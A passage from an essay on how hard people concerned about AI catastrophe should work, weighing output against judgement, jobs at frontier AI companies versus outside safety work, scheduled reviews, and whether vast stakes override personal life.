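| 0.51 | 0.49 | No amount is enough |

On Pencavel's curve, working 63 hours a week instead of 49 raises output by only 14%. If p starts at 0.55, a fall of 0.6 percentage points cancels the gain.

These results depend on a failure doing as much harm as a success does good. If it does only half as much, the fall in p from 0.55 to 0.53 cancels only a 10% increase in output. Nobody can measure p to within two percentage points, so Anna could never confirm that a hard month had lowered it.

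A deeper problem with applying the table to odds like Karnofsky's is that many of his reasons for staying near 50% concern questions that more sleep won't settle, such as whether human control of the universe would be a good thing. If p is close to 0.5 because nobody can answer such questions, tiredness may barely change it. Judgement makes more difference to the smaller risks, such as insulting an official or missing a loophole in a draft. So the people with the worst odds in the table don't always have the most to gain from slowing down.

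### The dispute over jobs at AI companies

Well-informed people disagree about whether the main effect of some jobs is good or bad. Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger but stayed in his job. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

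Shortly after leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR, Joe Benton argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He accepts that insiders have far better information and resources than outsiders, but he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of releasing the next model.

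Karnofsky thinks many of the companies' leaders don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and he rejects the idea that the companies would all like to slow down and are waiting for one another. If everyone who shares his worries left, he expects progress would slow only slightly and the remaining companies would welcome the news. A careful company at the front can develop cheap safety measures that competitors copy, try out policies that governments later require, and report what the most advanced systems can do.

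The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave similar reasons when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to work on the character of its models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he judges that the company does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that a job can be worth doing even at a company that makes the world worse. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, argues, however, that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, and that a contract may forbid that researcher to take an important discovery elsewhere.

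The two sides would have to settle how much a company changes the risk of catastrophe and how much of that change to assign to each employee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with 5,000 employees raises the risk by one percentage point, which is 10,000 microdooms, or two per employee. A safety researcher there who averts ten microdooms has a net effect of eight. If the same person could avert six at an outside evaluator, the company job is better. If the company instead raises the risk by three points, each employee's share is six, the researcher's net effect falls to four, and the outside job is better. But Karnofsky thinks a careful company lowers the risk, in which case the share adds to the researcher's effect. Dividing the change equally is also crude, since a safety researcher may speed up the company's model development far less than the average engineer does, or more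 if the research makes the models easier to sell.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) says that work on safety research, security or release policies can be among the best options available, while most other jobs mainly help the company build powerful AI faster. 80,000 Hours last revised this advice substantially in August 2024, before the incidents that alarmed many of the companies' own staff. The article also rejects the common excuse that somebody else would do the harmful work anyway. A company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up.

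Both sides have interests in the outcome. Karnofsky has a large financial stake because his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, his own safety organisation. Neither fact shows who is right. For somebody with a good offer from both kinds of employer, I would give some weight to how easy each job would be to leave, because they might discover that the work is harmful and need to be able to afford to resign.

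### Does effort distort judgement?

Bengio's history fits the third premise of the argument for trying less hard. He writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. Coxon describes Anthropic employees who have accepted the race as inevitable and concentrate on making their part of it safe. They may have stopped asking whether to take part, though they may also be right that the race would continue without them.

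In these cases, the trouble seems to come more from attachment to a project than from long hours. Someone who works 30 hours a week for a high salary has the same reasons to believe the work is useful. Carlsmith worries about being surrounded by colleagues with similar views and about owning shares in the company, and working fewer hours would fix neither problem. Working hard can improve judgement if the extra hours go into reading critics or checking results.

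Some defenders of the premise make the stronger claim that wanting something and expecting it are hard to separate in the brain, so any strong goal biases perception. Critics answer that the two are plainly different, since a hungry person doesn't believe that dinner is already on the table. Even if the stronger claim is wrong, wishful thinking is common. People can often correct it when they get quick feedback. An engineer who badly wants a bridge to stand will find out if it falls, but someone who hopes to improve the year 3000 never gets that feedback.

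It is therefore better to ask people to pursue a fixed plan less hard than to ask them to do less of everything. If Anna cuts her week from 55 hours to 45 and never reconsiders her clause, her judgement about it may not improve at all, but it might if she spends five of the ten hours she frees with an engineer who thinks the clause is useless.

### Sprints and scheduled reviews

One proposed remedy is to work intensely for a fixed period and then stop to review the direction. Karnofsky suggests something close to this in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, on Cold Takes, advising safety researchers to take perhaps one day every few months to think about how their work fits into the larger picture. Four such days take up 1.6% of a 250-day working year. If p is 0.55, they make up for the lost time by raising it to 0.551.

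The case for the sprint is weaker than the case for the review. Suppose Anna works 63 hours a week for six weeks and 35 hours a week for the next two. Her average is 56 hours, but on Pencavel's curve she produces about 6% less than if she worked 56 hours every week, because the hours she adds above 56 produce less than the hours she gives up below it. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, adds that a long week may leave too little time to recover before the next one. Sprints make sense when the work has a real deadline, but otherwise a steady week that includes reviews should do better.

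A review also needs safeguards against the bias it is supposed to catch. After six weeks of work, Anna will want to believe it was worthwhile. Before she starts, she could write down what would change her mind, such as evidence that the test can't detect a hidden loyalty, and later let a colleague judge whether it has happened. Similarly, before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from the public writing he wanted to do. Some reviews also have to happen earlier than scheduled, such as checking the rule for harmful effects in week three if the minister will sign it in week four.

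### Can the stakes require a person to give up everything else?

Sceptics ask people who believe AI could decide humanity's future why they work normal hours, and why they have hobbies or children at all. The question has force under the simplest form of consequentialism, which requires people to do whatever has the best results overall and counts Anna's happiness no more than a stranger's. If a career averts ten microdooms, it saves 80,000 living people in expectation, or one for every hour of an 80,000-hour career, so taking an evening off means saving about three fewer people.

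Consequentialists usually reply that people who neglect their health and friends soon work badly. This is true of many people, and the peak in the effort model already reflects some of it. But the reply justifies keeping a friendship only while it helps the work. Somebody whose work suffers because they spend 20 hours a week caring for a sick father would still have to stop. The peak also limits only working hours, so it doesn't protect a person's savings or their wish to have children.

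Other philosophers defend a personal prerogative, a permission to give one's own life extra weight. Bernard Williams argued that it is unreasonable to require people to drop the commitments that give them a reason to live whenever doing so would produce more good overall. Susan Wolf doubted that a person devoted entirely to doing good would be an attractive model for anyone, since such a life would have no room for things like learning the oboe. Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may weigh their own interests some number of times, M, as heavily as other people's. They would then have to make a sacrifice only if the good it did for others was more than M times their own loss.

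Very large stakes outweigh a prerogative of this kind. A life of 80 years contains about 700,000 hours. If giving up an hour of leisure is as bad as losing 1/700,000 of a life, and an hour's work saves one life in expectation, Anna may keep the hour only if M is at least 700,000. If the estimate of ten microdooms assumed that her work was sure to help, and p is really 0.55, the hour saves a tenth of a life in expectation, and M still has to be at least 70,000. Even a person who counts herself 1,000 times as much as a stranger, which already seems a lot, would have to spend every productive hour on AI.

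Given these numbers, a prerogative can protect someone only if it limits the total that morality can require of them, whatever the benefit. Such a limit seems right for ordinary lives, but it is hard to say where it should be. Few people would excuse someone who refused to miss a concert if missing it were certain to save humanity. Anna never has such certainty, because she has only a one-in-many-thousands share in a collective effort, on an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. This is a reason to doubt that the calculation can require her to give up her father or her health, but a weaker reason for her to refuse an extra hour of work on a Thursday.

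Brennan proposes replacing guilt with ambition. People who see helping as an opportunity in this way don't need to find the exact limit of their duty, because they aren't trying to fulfil one. This may also help their judgement, since someone who has given up a marriage for a project has a strong motive not to notice that the project has failed.

But the idea of opportunity applies only to helping. On most moral views, harming people is worse than failing to help them, and an engineer's prerogative to spend Sunday with the family doesn't extend to building something that endangers everybody else. 80,000 Hours similarly says that common sense gives people a strong reason to avoid harmful work even if somebody else would do it. So a person could have no duty to work on AI safety and still have to resign from a well-paid job that makes AI more dangerous.

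Karnofsky's advice is "Jog, don't sprint." He recommends working "intensely but sustainably", but in the same essay he also says to find a good job and work about as hard as one would at any other. The two differ, since some ordinary jobs are not intense, but his reasoning supports both. He thinks the difference between achieving nothing and doing enormous good comes mostly from the choice of job, skill at it and judgement about the risks. He has seen people who go all in damage their open-mindedness, mental health and decisions. He also doubts that anyone can take in the full stakes emotionally and function well. His advice rests on his own observations, not a study, and it leaves open whether the stakes could demand 60 hours a week from the rare person who could work that much without harm.

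It is still good advice for a field to give. On Pencavel's curve, a team working 60-hour weeks produces 24% more than one working 45-hour weeks. If one good candidate in five won't work 60-hour weeks, the gain disappears. The candidates who refuse are also likely to include parents and people with senior jobs elsewhere, whose experience the field lacks.

Suppose the committee votes on Anna's clause on the day of her sister's wedding. If a colleague can answer the members' questions, she loses almost nothing by going to the wedding. But if she is the only person who understands the test, she has a painful choice, and no estimate of microdooms is accurate enough to settle it. She could have avoided that choice by spending an afternoon in the spring explaining the test to someone else.
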